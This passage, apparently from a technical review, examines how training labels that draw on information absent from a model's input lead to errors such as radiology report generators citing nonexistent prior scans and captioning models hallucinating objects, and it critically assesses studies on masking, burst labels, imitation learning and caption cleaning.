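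Liu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because their model scores well on RayIoU and poorly on mIoU. But BEVFormer and FB-Occ are other groups' models, and the thick roads are visible in pictures of the output. The results suggest that masking removes some harmful labels and that mIoU greatly overstates the benefit.

The masks may also exclude too much. They depend on what the cameras see now, but the model also receives earlier images, in which the bicycle may have been visible. Liu and colleagues object that using these masks reduces the task to estimating the distance of visible surfaces, so their rays can start from places the car visits earlier or later in the recording. This tests whether a model can complete a scene, but a ray from a later position may reach a bicycle that no camera has yet seen, so the test again includes some information the model does not have.

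Developers have not settled on one approach to masking. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review, reports that most networks improve slightly with masked training. *FMOcc* (2025) trains without the mask because masking may lead a model to disregard everything beyond the visible region, and it compares masked and unmasked methods in separate groups. Separate groups are sensible because masking alone can shift mIoU by 15 points. *STCOcc* (2025) reports RayIoU alongside mIoU because mIoU covers only what is currently visible.

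### Empty frames with an animal's name

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. It starts when it senses heat or motion and usually takes a burst of pictures, about one per second. The animal may have left before the last picture, but the label often applies to the whole burst.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, report that in Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million images, one species label sometimes covers up to ten frames when the animal is in only a few of them. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which describes a model trained on images from across the tree of life, mentions records of up to 10,000 camera-trap images with a single label. A record labelled "duck" may also contain a swan and a goose. The model's developers kept only records with at most 15 images and removed empty frames with MegaDetector,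 a program that finds animals in camera-trap pictures.

This filter makes errors because MegaDetector misses some animals. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found that treating every picture without a detection as empty reduced performance by up to 18.5%. If the same rule were used to clean training data, it would probably discard many pictures of small, dark or half-hidden animals along with the empty ones.

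Sometimes the animal is in the frame but can be identified only from the full burst of photos. *Sequence Information Channel Concatenation for Improving Camera Trap Image Burst Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rabbit at night that appears as two bright dots because its eyes reflect the flash. The dots may look like noise in one picture, but over several pictures they move like a rabbit.

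Even when every frame is labelled separately, the labels can depend on other frames. Beery and colleagues note that when a frame is difficult, biologists flip through the rest of the sequence to track the animal. For their dataset, crowd workers drew a box around each animal in each image, following instructions that named the animal based on the biologists' label for the sequence. The boxes therefore show which frames contain an animal, but the species label may still come from another frame.

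The averaging result implies that a single-image classifier learns from the empty pictures how often hares visit each camera's location, which is useless at a new camera. Suppose one camera records 300 bursts of a hare and 100 false alarms, with three pictures in each, and only the third picture of each hare burst is empty. The camera then has 300 empty pictures labelled "hare" and 300 labelled "empty", so the best hare probability for an empty picture there is 0.5. A second camera with 50 hare bursts and 400 false alarms has 50 empty pictures labelled "hare" and 1,200 labelled "empty", so the best probability there is 0.04. If the test labels also come from bursts, a prediction of "hare" on an empty picture from a hare burst is counted as correct.

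Beery and colleagues found that classifiers depend heavily on location. Their classifier's error rate was 19.06% at cameras it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones. Beery and colleagues had removed the empty images for this experiment, so burst labels can't be the cause. The error rate also rose at new cameras, from 8.14% to 19.56%, for a classifier that received only the cropped animals.

How much burst labels harm a classifier remains uncertain. A direct test would train two classifiers on the same pictures, one with burst labels and one with frame labels, but recent studies have mostly handled bursts in other ways. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) keeps only the middle picture of each Snapshot Serengeti burst, though the animal may not be in it. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026)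 puts each whole burst in either the training set or the test set, so that near-identical pictures don't end up in both, but then treats every picture as an independent example.

If biologists only want to know which animals passed, the model can classify the whole burst instead, so that the label no longer depends on context the model can't see. *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026) describes the winning entry in a 2021 competition, which averages its predictions over all the non-empty pictures in a sequence. When Beery and colleagues took the most confident answer from each sequence, the error at new cameras fell from 41.04% to 34.53%.

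### Copying a demonstrator who sees more

A student that imitates a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's average action, as described earlier. This can do more harm than averaging in classification, because the student's actions determine what it sees next, and it may first need to look for information the teacher already has.

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with a charger at one end, 50 steps away. The charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot can see only one step ahead. Its best plan is to choose a direction and keep going until it can see the end of the corridor, which takes 49 steps. Half the time the charger is there, one step away. Otherwise the robot turns round and walks 99 steps to the other end. The average of 1 and 99 is 50, so the robot needs 49 + 50 = 99 steps on average.

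Now suppose the robot wanders in training while a teacher with a map names the correct direction at every position. When the robot can't see either end, the teacher says "left" in half of the training runs and "right" in the other half. A robot that copies this advice goes left or right at random at each step and mostly retraces its path. A random walk takes k² steps on average to get k steps away from its start, so the robot needs an average of 49² = 2,401 steps to come within sight of an end and 2,451 to reach the charger. The robot never learned to pick one direction and check it, even though all the teacher's advice was correct.

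The example is adapted from Weihs and colleagues, who also tested a two-dimensional version in which they varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when they copied a teacher with the same range of vision, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. The largest differences in range did not always give the worst results.

Weihs and colleagues also ran the task with the locked door and its unknown code. Students that only copied the teacher scored −0.59 on average, and students that learned only by trial and error scored 0. Their method has the student copy the teacher where it can predict the teacher's action from its own observations, and learn by trial and error elsewhere. Students trained this way scored 1, the highest expected score possible without the teacher's knowledge.

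In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to copy an expert program that has access to everything in the simulator. The expert originally braked for pedestrians the model couldn't see and passed close to other cars because it had their exact speeds. The researchers changed it to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the model's camera view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars at junctions.

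The expert drove no better or worse after these changes, but its student improved. On a benchmark of routes about 2 kilometres long, the student's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.51 to 34.05. The amount of training data and the student's design were the same, and each figure is an average over three trained models. On routes of about 150 metres, the score rose only from 83.56 to 84.94.

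This is better evidence than most of the results on labelled images, because the researchers changed what the teacher could use and measured how well the student performed the task. But they tested two changes together, restricting the teacher's view and making it drive more cautiously. Some of the gain may come from the caution, since a student that makes small errors benefits from wider margins even if it sees everything the teacher sees.

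Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the mismatch by giving the student more information. The expert follows a detailed route, while the student originally received only the next target point on it. When they added the previous and following points and switched earlier from one point to the next, a revised student's score rose from 87.26 to 89.29 on the short routes. On the long routes it rose from 40.70 to 42.13, which is within the variation between training runs.

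## Medical reports written with information the image lacks

In the driving experiments, a student learned from an expert who could see more of the road. Models that write medical reports learn from radiologists in much the same way. Hospitals archive each scan with the radiologist's report, and developers train report generators on these pairs. The report is the label, and the model learns to predict each word of it from the image and the words before it.

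A radiologist writes a report to tell a doctor what is wrong with a patient and whether it is getting better, not to describe a single image. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists what radiologists routinely use when they report on a chest X-ray: views from other angles, the patient's earlier scans, the indication (the symptoms or question that led to the scan) and notes on how the image was taken. In ultrasound, the examiner also watches the organs live while moving the probe, and saves only a few still images. Many report generators receive only a single image.

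### Comparisons with scans the model never received

The most conspicuous result is that report generators refer to priors, or earlier examinations of the same patient, that they have never received. For example, they write that the outline of the heart is "stable". Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) named this problem in the title of their paper, *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*. They searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports, for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This is an overcount, because the most common keyword, "change", also appears in phrases like "emphysematous changes", which describe damaged lungs without comparing them to an earlier examination.

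The averaging result explains why a model learns to do this. Suppose 1,000 training images show similarly enlarged hearts. The radiologist had an earlier scan for 600 of these patients, and wrote "heart size is unchanged" for 450 of them and "the heart has grown" for the other 150. She had no earlier scan for the remaining 400, so she wrote "the heart is enlarged". A model that samples from the learned probabilities will refer to an earlier scan in 60% of its reports on such images. A model that always picks the most likely wording will write "heart size is unchanged" every time, even for patients having their first X-ray.

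Some of these comparisons will happen to be true, but they are still hallucinations because nothing in the model's input supports them. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that radiologists have to check and correct each one. The comparison can also replace useful information, since a reader of "cardiac size is unchanged" still doesn't know whether the heart is enlarged.

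### Removing the comparisons from the training reports

Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of editing the archived reports. In one, a classifier flagged sentences that referred to an earlier exam, and the language model GPT-3 rewrote them. They estimated that this would cost $16,560 for all of MIMIC-CXR, compared with $92,000 if GPT-3 processed every sentence. They chose a cheaper method, in which a smaller model called GILBERT marks words for deletion. They trained it on 80% of the 103 hand-edited reports they had prepared.

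Deleting words can garble a sentence, as when GILBERT turned one description into "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization". Sentences like "heart size is stable" are harder to fix, because deleting the comparison leaves no information about the heart, and the sentence alone doesn't show whether the heart was normal. For their test set, Ramesh and colleagues asked a radiologist and two medical students to replace such sentences with a description of the heart's current state.

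They then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that assembles reports from existing reports or sentences that best match the image. In the best configuration, BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference report, rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. This is a relative improvement of 2.57%, though the abstract calls it absolute. The gain is hard to interpret because the experts had removed comparisons from the reference reports too. A system could score higher by leaving out "unchanged", without describing the image any better.

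Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, found that their model, RadTex, referred to prior scans in 43.0% of its reports. They deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" and trained the model again. The references fell by 99.8%, and the clinical F1 score, which compares the diseases mentioned in the generated and original reports, fell by 4.0%. Some of that loss probably comes from deleting whole sentences, since a sentence like "the effusion has grown compared with the prior scan" also records the presence of an effusion (fluid around the lung).

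Quigley and colleagues used the same keyword search to choose the sentences and to measure the result, which makes the 99.8% less impressive. A model trained without the word "prior" will seldom write it. A search for "prior" and "compar" also misses "unchanged", which was more common than "prior" in Ramesh and colleagues' count. A sample report from the final RadTex model still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" effusion.

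The deletion did have a benefit that doesn't depend on this search. Quigley and colleagues also used the image-processing part of RadTex to classify nine findings. Its AUC was 79.3% when they removed the references from the training reports and 78.7% when they left them in. The difference is small, but it suggests that text that can't be inferred from the image slightly impairs what a model learns about images.

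### Training on pairs of reports

Banerjee and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to write reports and trained it to prefer reports without comparisons. They selected 19,806 training reports that contained the string "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 kept lines without a comparison, rewrote lines that combined a comparison with a description of the current image ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present"), and removed lines that contained only a comparison.

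Each original report and its edited version form a pair. The method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the edited report relative to that of the original. Let x be the model's input, y⁺ the edited report and y⁻ the original. Let π be the probability the model assigns to a report, and π₀ the probability it assigned before this training. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

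where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the ratios. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.693. It falls as the model comes to favour the edited report more than it used to.

Most lines are the same in both versions, and lowering the probability of the original can also make the model less likely to write these harmless lines. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried giving the identical lines full weight, half weight or none. For comparison, they trained a model only to imitate the edited reports. The table shows the results on 1,383 test cases, except for the last column, which comes from a blind review of 33 cases by a radiologist or a trainee. RadGraph-F1 measures how much clinical content the model's reports share with the edited test reports, and higher is better.

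| Training | Lines per report that refer to a prior | Reports with at least one such line | RadGraph-F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 1.34 | 52% | 0.192 | 64% |
| imitating edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 0.252 | 61% |
| pairs, identical lines at full weight | 0.42 | 27% | 0.193 | 64% |
| pairs, identical lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 0.176 | 85% |
| pairs, identical lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 0.195 | 70% |

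Training on pairs reduced the lines that refer to prior exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Banerjee and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy at half weight as slight, but the reviewers found major errors in 28 of the half-weight model's 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. With so few cases, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Full weight looks like the best compromise, since it removed about two-thirds of the references with no measurable loss of accuracy.

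Banerjee and colleagues' data do not support their further conclusion that better training data alone can't solve the problem. They base it on the finding that imitating the edited reports barely helped, but GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from those reports. About 23,000 lines still contained a reference, or 1.17 per report, and the model that imitated the reports produced 1.28. It seems to have learned what the edited reports contained, so the experiment does not show what training on clean reports would have done. Training on pairs has the practical advantage that it can work with imperfect edits, because it uses the difference between the two versions.

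When a report had a comparison section, which named the earlier scan the radiologist had used, Banerjee and colleagues included that section in the model's prompt. In those cases the model had evidence that an earlier scan existed, but not of what it showed.

### Giving the model the missing context

Developers can also add the radiologist's context to the model input. Kang and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays along with other views, the indication, the technique and up to two earlier studies with their reports. Cases without earlier studies got a different prompt, so a model could learn to make comparisons mainly when the prompt contained an earlier study.

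To test this, they trained two versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical language model that accepts images, one with context and one without. They then withheld the context from both and searched the generated reports for 33 words such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". The table gives the share of reports with at least one of these words. A report's findings section describes the image, and its impression section summarises the diagnosis.

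| Section | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

These counts cover every case in the evaluation sets, including patients who had earlier scans. Even for those patients, the comparisons are unsupported because Kang and colleagues withheld the earlier scans. The percentages are rough because the word list also matches some harmless uses, such as "recent" in "recent surgery". They are not comparable with the 43.0% for RadTex or the 52% in Banerjee and colleagues' study, which come from different word lists.

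A quarter of the impressions still contained such a word. One likely reason is that some patients with no earlier scan in the dataset had one elsewhere. Their radiologists' reports refer to that scan, so the model learns to write comparisons even when the prompt includes no earlier study.

When Kang and colleagues also supplied the context in testing, reports matched the radiologists' findings better. On a score from 0 to 100, MedGemma-4B rose from 40.2 to 43.4 on the findings section of the test set and from 52.7 to 57.1 on the impression. Earlier studies accounted for little of this gain. Kang and colleagues added the kinds of context one at a time, and adding the earlier studies and the comparison line last raised the score by 0.3 points for findings and 1.2 for impressions, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 for extra views. These figures depend on the order in which the context was added, and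 they don't measure whether the comparisons were correct.

Evidence on newer commercial systems is thinner. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe their company's model, which accepts earlier scans and clinical history, and illustrate the effect of context with single cases. One X-ray showed many small tumours that had spread to the lungs. Harrison.Rad identified the tumours from the image alone. Without the patient's history, three general-purpose models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Claude Opus 4.7) reported probable pneumonia. When the prompt included the fact that the patient was on chemotherapy for a tumour of pregnancy tissue, Gemini and Claude switched to the correct diagnosis, while GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia.

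In another case, all the models received a current and an earlier X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. Harrison.Rad and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that it had worsened. Gemini reported an enlarged heart and Claude reported two catheters, none of which were there, and Claude also missed a large effusion. An earlier scan can therefore give a model a basis for comparison without preventing other false findings. The company chose these cases itself, so they show what can happen but not how often.

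Unsupported statements remain common even when developers target them directly. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, built a generator that looks up reports on similar images in its training data and gives less weight to retrieved text that the current image does not support. It does not receive the patient's earlier scans. Two physicians assessed its reports on 22 examinations from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They found unsupported comparisons in 9 of its reports and 20 of a baseline model's, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 7 of its reports and 15 of the baseline's.

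But 20 of the 22 reports still contained at least one wrong or unsupported statement, as did all 22 from the baseline. Fan and colleagues call the assessment exploratory, and they could not confirm which files the physicians had seen or whether the review was properly blind. One of their sample reports from MIMIC-CXR also describes part of the chest as "stable". The radiologist had used the same word, so a text-matching score would reward the model for a comparison it could not make.

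### Ultrasound findings that were never saved

References to prior exams are easy to find with a keyword search because they use a small set of words. Other unsupported statements look like ordinary descriptions, so a keyword search would miss them. For example, an ultrasound report may correctly describe a smooth-edged lump in the left breast that the examiner saw live, although neither saved image shows it.

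Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Report Imitation*, therefore check each statement against the saved images. They used breast, thyroid and liver examinations with two images each, and built the training data for their model, CAMEO, as follows:

1. They split each report into points that state one fact, such as the presence of a lump or the sharpness of its edge.
2. Two AI models independently label each point as visible, partially visible, unsupported or excluded, and record which image supports it. A statement that something is absent counts as visible only if the saved images would have shown it.
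3. A third model settles disagreements.
4. Visible points become statements the generator should reproduce. Partially visible points become qualified statements, and unsupported points become examples of claims to decline.

Excluded points are dropped. A report's coverage is the share of its remaining points that are fully visible. If a report has ten points, of which one is excluded, five are fully visible, two are partially visible and two are unsupported, its coverage is 5/9, or 56%. Yang and colleagues did not discard reports just because their coverage was low, since the model can still learn from them what not to claim.

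To check the labels, a radiologist made 301 judgements from the saved images and the separate points, without seeing the models' labels. The radiologist found no support in the images for 25.2% of the points that were not excluded. In 78.9% of cases, the models agreed with the radiologist on whether a point had any support, with an F1 of 84.8%.

That agreement is modest, because labelling every point as supported would have been right about 75% of the time. If the three figures refer to the same set of points, they imply that the models caught about 80% of the unsupported points and wrongly rejected about 21% of the supported ones. In that case, filtering would still reduce the unsupported share of the accepted points from 25% to about 8%, but it would also discard about a fifth of the supported points.

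Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one radiologist, and a second might have judged some findings differently. The check also measures what a person can see in the images. As the mitosis study showed, a model could still recover a finding from a cue that people miss.

Yang and colleagues then trained several versions of a generator pretrained on general ultrasound data. A language model checked the output against the verified points for omissions, wrong statements and unsupported additions, and their clinical score combines these on a scale from 0 to 100.

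| Further training | Clinical score |
|---|---|
| none | 55.7 |
| original reports | 61.3 |
| reports rebuilt from verified points | 63.0 |
| rebuilt reports plus questions about which image supports what | 71.4 |
| the same, plus preference training | 74.2 |

Removing unsupported statements from the reports added only 1.7 points. The largest gain came with the questions, which ask, for example, whether a finding is visible in the first image, the second, both or neither. The preference training used pairs like those of Banerjee and colleagues, but some of the rejected reports contained unsupported additions and others were overcautious and left out visible findings. Without the overcautious examples, a model could avoid hallucinations by writing that everything looks normal.

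The clinical score is biased towards models trained on the verified points, because the test references came from the same procedure. A radiologist's blind ratings of 30 cases are better evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the full method averaged 3.57 and the model trained on original reports averaged 2.73. The full method scored higher in 22 cases and lower in 5. These ratings compare the whole method with ordinary report training, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

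The full model still left out much of what was visible. It scored 56.4 out of 100 for avoiding omissions (44.4 on thyroid images) and 90.5 for avoiding unsupported additions.

### Disease labels extracted from reports

Developers who want a classifier instead of a report generator often reduce each report to a list of diseases. A program searches the text and records, for instance, that the report mentions pneumonia but rules out a collapsed lung. This gives hundreds of thousands of labels without anyone looking at an image again. The labels depend on what else the radiologist knew about the patient and on what she thought worth mentioning. She might call a faint shadow pneumonia because the patient has a fever, or omit an enlarged heart that the patient's doctors already know about.

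*VisualCheXbert* (2021) compared labels taken from radiology reports with labels radiologists assigned by looking at the X-rays. Radiologists who labelled the reports missed diseases that were present on the image. They were experts who understood the reports, so better reading of the text would not fix this.

The study's solution was to train a language model to predict the image label from the report. The model can learn regular differences between reports and image labels, for example that one condition is often visible when a report mentions only another. When tested against radiologists' labels of the images, the model had an average F1 score across conditions 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of the radiologists who had labelled the reports. The gain depends on whether uncertain report labels are mapped in the most pessimistic or the most optimistic way. The model's average score was also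 0.14 higher than that of a common approach based on an earlier rule-based program.

These labels are closer to input-only labels, although nobody looked at the individual image to make them. Two patients with identically worded reports get the same labels even if their X-rays differ. *VisualCheXbert* only hypothesizes that training on these labels would produce better image classifiers.

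## Captions and explanations that say more than the image shows

Vision-language models, which take an image and produce text, learn from ordinary captions as well as from medical reports. Many of these captions are alt-text, the short descriptions that websites attach to their images. Whoever writes the alt-text usually knows who is in the picture and where and when it was taken, which a model often can't work out from the pixels.

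*Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on alt-text with the names left in. The model captioned a picture of the singer Jimmy Barnes performing at the Sydney Entertainment Centre as Justin Bieber performing at the Billboard Music Awards at the MGM. The picture shows a singer on a stage, but the model had to guess the name, the event and the venue.

### Replacing names with general terms

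Sharma and colleagues started from more than 5 billion web images and ended up with about 3.3 million captioned ones for training. After discarding unsuitable images and badly formed text, they processed the captions as follows:

1. They discard a picture if no word in its alt-text matches any label that an image classifier assigns to it. This removes about 60% of the pairs that reach this step.
2. They delete dates, durations, locations such as "in Los Angeles", and modifiers such as numbers and proper nouns.
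3. They look up the remaining names in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replace each name with its general term.
4. They drop captions that contain rare terms, keeping only those whose terms all occur more than 100 times.

Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* replaces names in captions with general terms. For example, a caption about Justin Timberlake at a named festival in Franklin, Tennessee, becomes "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". Google replaces the names because a model cannot infer some of them from the pixels and, even when it can, struggles to learn fine-grained identification and sentence writing at the same time. Google suggests treating identification as a separate task that could also use data such as GPS coordinates.

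The replacement depends only on the type of word, so it sometimes removes facts that are visible in the picture. A caption about two sculptures loses the word "two", and one about a British Airways plane loses the airline's name, which may be painted on the side.

It also leaves in facts that are not visible. A caption about the former Miss World Priyanka Chopra becomes "actor on the red carpet", although "actor" comes from her Knowledge Graph entry and not from the picture. A model can learn that people on red carpets are often actors and guess "actor" for a new image, which is safer than guessing a particular name.

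In a sample of about 4,000 finished captions, at least two of three human raters judged 90.3% to be good. That rating covers only finished captions, so it doesn't show how much the replacement helped. Nebbia and Kovashka (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining*. They report that a model matches captions to the objects in an image better after general terms replace the names.

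### Guessing from the other words

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the caption one word at a time. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Its developers first trained the projector on images paired with text, then fine-tuned the model on example instructions with answers.

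The model predicts each word from the image and all the earlier words, so the earlier words can help it predict objects that the encoder can't detect.

Suppose 1,000 training pictures show laid tables on which the cutlery is too small for the encoder to detect, and half of the captions mention a fork. Of the 400 captions that first mention a knife, 380 then mention a fork, compared with 120 of the other 600. A model that ignores the earlier words does best by giving "fork" a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that uses them can give "fork" a probability of 0.95 after "knife" and 0.2 otherwise, which lowers the loss to 0.380 nats. It achieves this by learning which words occur together, and it still can't detect forks in the pictures.

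In training, the earlier words in a caption came from someone who knew what was on the table, so the word "knife" was evidence of a fork, and the model learned to use it as a proxy cue. In use, the model writes the earlier words itself. If it guesses that there is a knife, it will still add a fork with a probability of 0.95, even though its guess isn't evidence of a fork.

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that captioning models sometimes mention objects that are not in the image. They compared these mistakes with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and one given only the preceding words. In one example, a captioning model added a fork to a plate of broccoli. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's first guess was "fork". Captioning models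 that hallucinated more also made mistakes closer to the text-only model's guesses.

On the standard test pictures, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the models' captions mentioned an object that was not there. The models had learned from COCO captions, whose writers described the pictures in front of them. So models can pick up misleading word associations even when annotators have little or no extra information, and undetectable objects are at most one cause of such errors among several.

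### Captions written from object lists

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *HallE-Control* that training captions that mention objects the model cannot detect are the most important cause of object hallucination. They studied the original LLaVA. GPT-4 wrote its detailed training captions without seeing the pictures, using the objects, bounding boxes and short captions that people had recorded for each COCO picture. GPT-4 had to include the listed objects in its caption.

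Zhai and colleagues inspected some of these captions and found that GPT-4 had not invented any objects. But the human lists contained objects that even people find hard to spot. One list for a street scene includes people behind the windows of a tram. In a restaurant picture, the clearest sign of one diner is a pair of hands. LLaVA's encoder received the pictures at only 224 by 224 pixels, so it probably missed many such objects.

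To test this explanation, Zhai and colleagues asked models to describe 100 pictures in detail, then used GPT-4 to compare the objects in each description with human annotations. The size of the language model made little difference, with 82% of descriptions naming an absent object at 7 billion parameters, 79% at 13 billion and 82% at 33 billion. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 80,000 to 158,000 examples raised the share from 72% to 82%.

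Higher resolution lowered it. The table shows the results for a model with 13 billion parameters. For the 112-pixel version, Zhai and colleagues shrank each picture to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, which removes detail without changing the size the encoder receives.

| Resolution in pixels | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that were absent | Annotated objects that were mentioned |
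|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 79% | 21.7% | 32.0% |
| 224 | 74% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| 336 | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% |

This result is consistent with hallucinations coming from captions that name undetectable objects, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. Higher resolution improves vision in general, and a model that can see that a table has no fork is less likely to mention one, whatever its training captions contained.

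The sample is also small. If we treat the captions at each resolution as independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between 112 and 336 pixels about one time in fifty. It would produce a difference as large as the one between 224 and 336 pixels about one time in eight.

Results for the 7-billion-parameter model are less clear. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 79% at both 224 and 336 pixels, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 21.7% to 18.9%. All five figures for this model at 224 pixels match those for the larger model at 112 pixels, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

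### Marking guesses and turning them down

Zhai and colleagues also ran a better test, changing the captions while keeping the resolution the same. They ran an image-tagging model called RAM on the COCO pictures and treated any listed object that RAM missed as undetectable. In one experiment, they fine-tuned LLaVA on its training captions with square brackets added around these objects. The model learned to bracket some of the objects in its own captions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, 63.9% of the bracketed objects were absent from the image, compared with 17.1% of the others.

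The reported 44% reduction in hallucination comes from this experiment. The share of absent objects fell from 25.3% to 14.0%, but the second figure includes bracketed objects in the total without counting any of them as errors. Each caption mentioned about 7.6 unbracketed objects and 1.6 bracketed ones. About 1.3 of the unbracketed objects and 1.0 of the bracketed ones were absent, which is 2.3 out of 9.2, or 25%. The model mentioned absent objects about as often as before, but it marked a little under half of them as guesses.

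The brackets are still useful because they tell readers which objects to doubt.

In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues added a control setting that makes the model guess more or less. They froze the model and trained one extra layer, a matrix W, just before the step that chooses the next word. If e is the vector the model would normally use to choose the word, the new vector is

e′ = e + εWe,

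where the user can set ε anywhere from −1 to 1. Zhai and colleagues trained W with ε = −1 on 10,000 captions that GPT-4 wrote from the detected objects alone, and with ε = 1 on 23,000 captions that also included undetected objects.

At ε = 1, 26.6% of the objects the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned were absent from the image. At ε = −1, the figure was 20.9%, which is 17% lower than the unmodified model's 25.3%. The captions still mentioned about the same share of the annotated objects, so the model did not simply become less thorough.

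In the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of absent objects was 6.4% at ε = −1, compared with 16.0% without the control. This model had also learned to use brackets, so some of the improvement may again come from uncounted guesses. The share was between 13.8% and 14.6% at the other three settings, so it dropped sharply at ε = −1 rather than changing gradually across the settings.

The control experiment supports the causal claim better than the resolution experiment, because the image and the encoder are the same at every setting. It shows that training on captions without undetectable objects can make a model guess less. But training on cautious captions could reduce hallucinations from any cause, so the result doesn't establish that the original captions caused most of the guessing.

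An object that RAM misses may also be inferable from the rest of the image. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat's paw reaching under a door. The cat's body is hidden, but the paw is good evidence for a caption that mentions a cat.

### Evidence from later work

The original LLaVA is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism again in LLaVA-1.5. They had it caption one picture, then calculated the probability it would have given each word without the image. Many of the probabilities hardly changed. This does not measure hallucination, because one picture is too small a sample and many words in any sentence are predictable from grammar alone.

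In their other, more informative test, they had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 descriptions and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the picture. It answered "no" in about 10% of cases, and a combination of object detectors tended to agree. In these cases the model apparently had enough visual information to reject the object but had mentioned it anyway, so sharper images would not fix such errors.

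More recent results on resolution are mixed. When Kulkarni gave his 2026 traffic system more frames or more pixels, its scene descriptions did not become more similar to the reference texts. Using a few frames at very high resolution lowered the similarity score by 0.077 on the competition's test, because the system began copying the text of distant shop signs. Even a correctly read sign lowers the score if the reference omits it, so these results don't show whether hallucinations became more or less common.

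The ultrasound study described earlier tested the effect of the text more directly, and removing unsupported statements from the training reports helped only a little.

### Explanations written without the video

Developers also train vision-language models on written reasoning so that the models explain their answers. In the traffic annotations that Kulkarni audited, one model described each video and a second model turned the description into questions, answers and explanations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who built the dataset, report in *From Detection to Understanding* that the second model, Gemma-4-31B, did not receive the video.

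The model that wrote the explanations therefore worked from a description instead of the video, but a model trained on them gets the video without that description. This applies to every explanation, including those that never mention a description.

About 120 annotators produced and checked the notes that the pipeline used for 910 of the videos, but they did not make the training labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that these checks do not cover the questions, answers and explanations that the pipeline generated afterwards. By contrast, for the 342 clips in *TAU-R1* (2026), people inspected every video and wrote a short summary of the event before a model added detail.

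A separate benchmark gives a rough idea of the pipeline's error rate. Zhang and colleagues used the pipeline to generate 960 annotations for 80 other clips, and four reviewers compared these with the videos. The reviewers corrected 17.7% of the questions and 37.1% of the answers. Most corrections changed a small detail, but in roughly 5–10% of the items for each task, they changed who was responsible, what caused the event or how to interpret it. Error rates in the training data may differ because its videos come from other sources.

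Kulkarni's phrase search, reported earlier, found that at least 10.1% of the explanations for scene descriptions, and about 1% of all explanations, openly cited such a description. A model trained on these explanations may cite a description it doesn't have, much as a radiology model can compare an X-ray with a scan it never received. Kulkarni did not report how often trained models cite missing descriptions.

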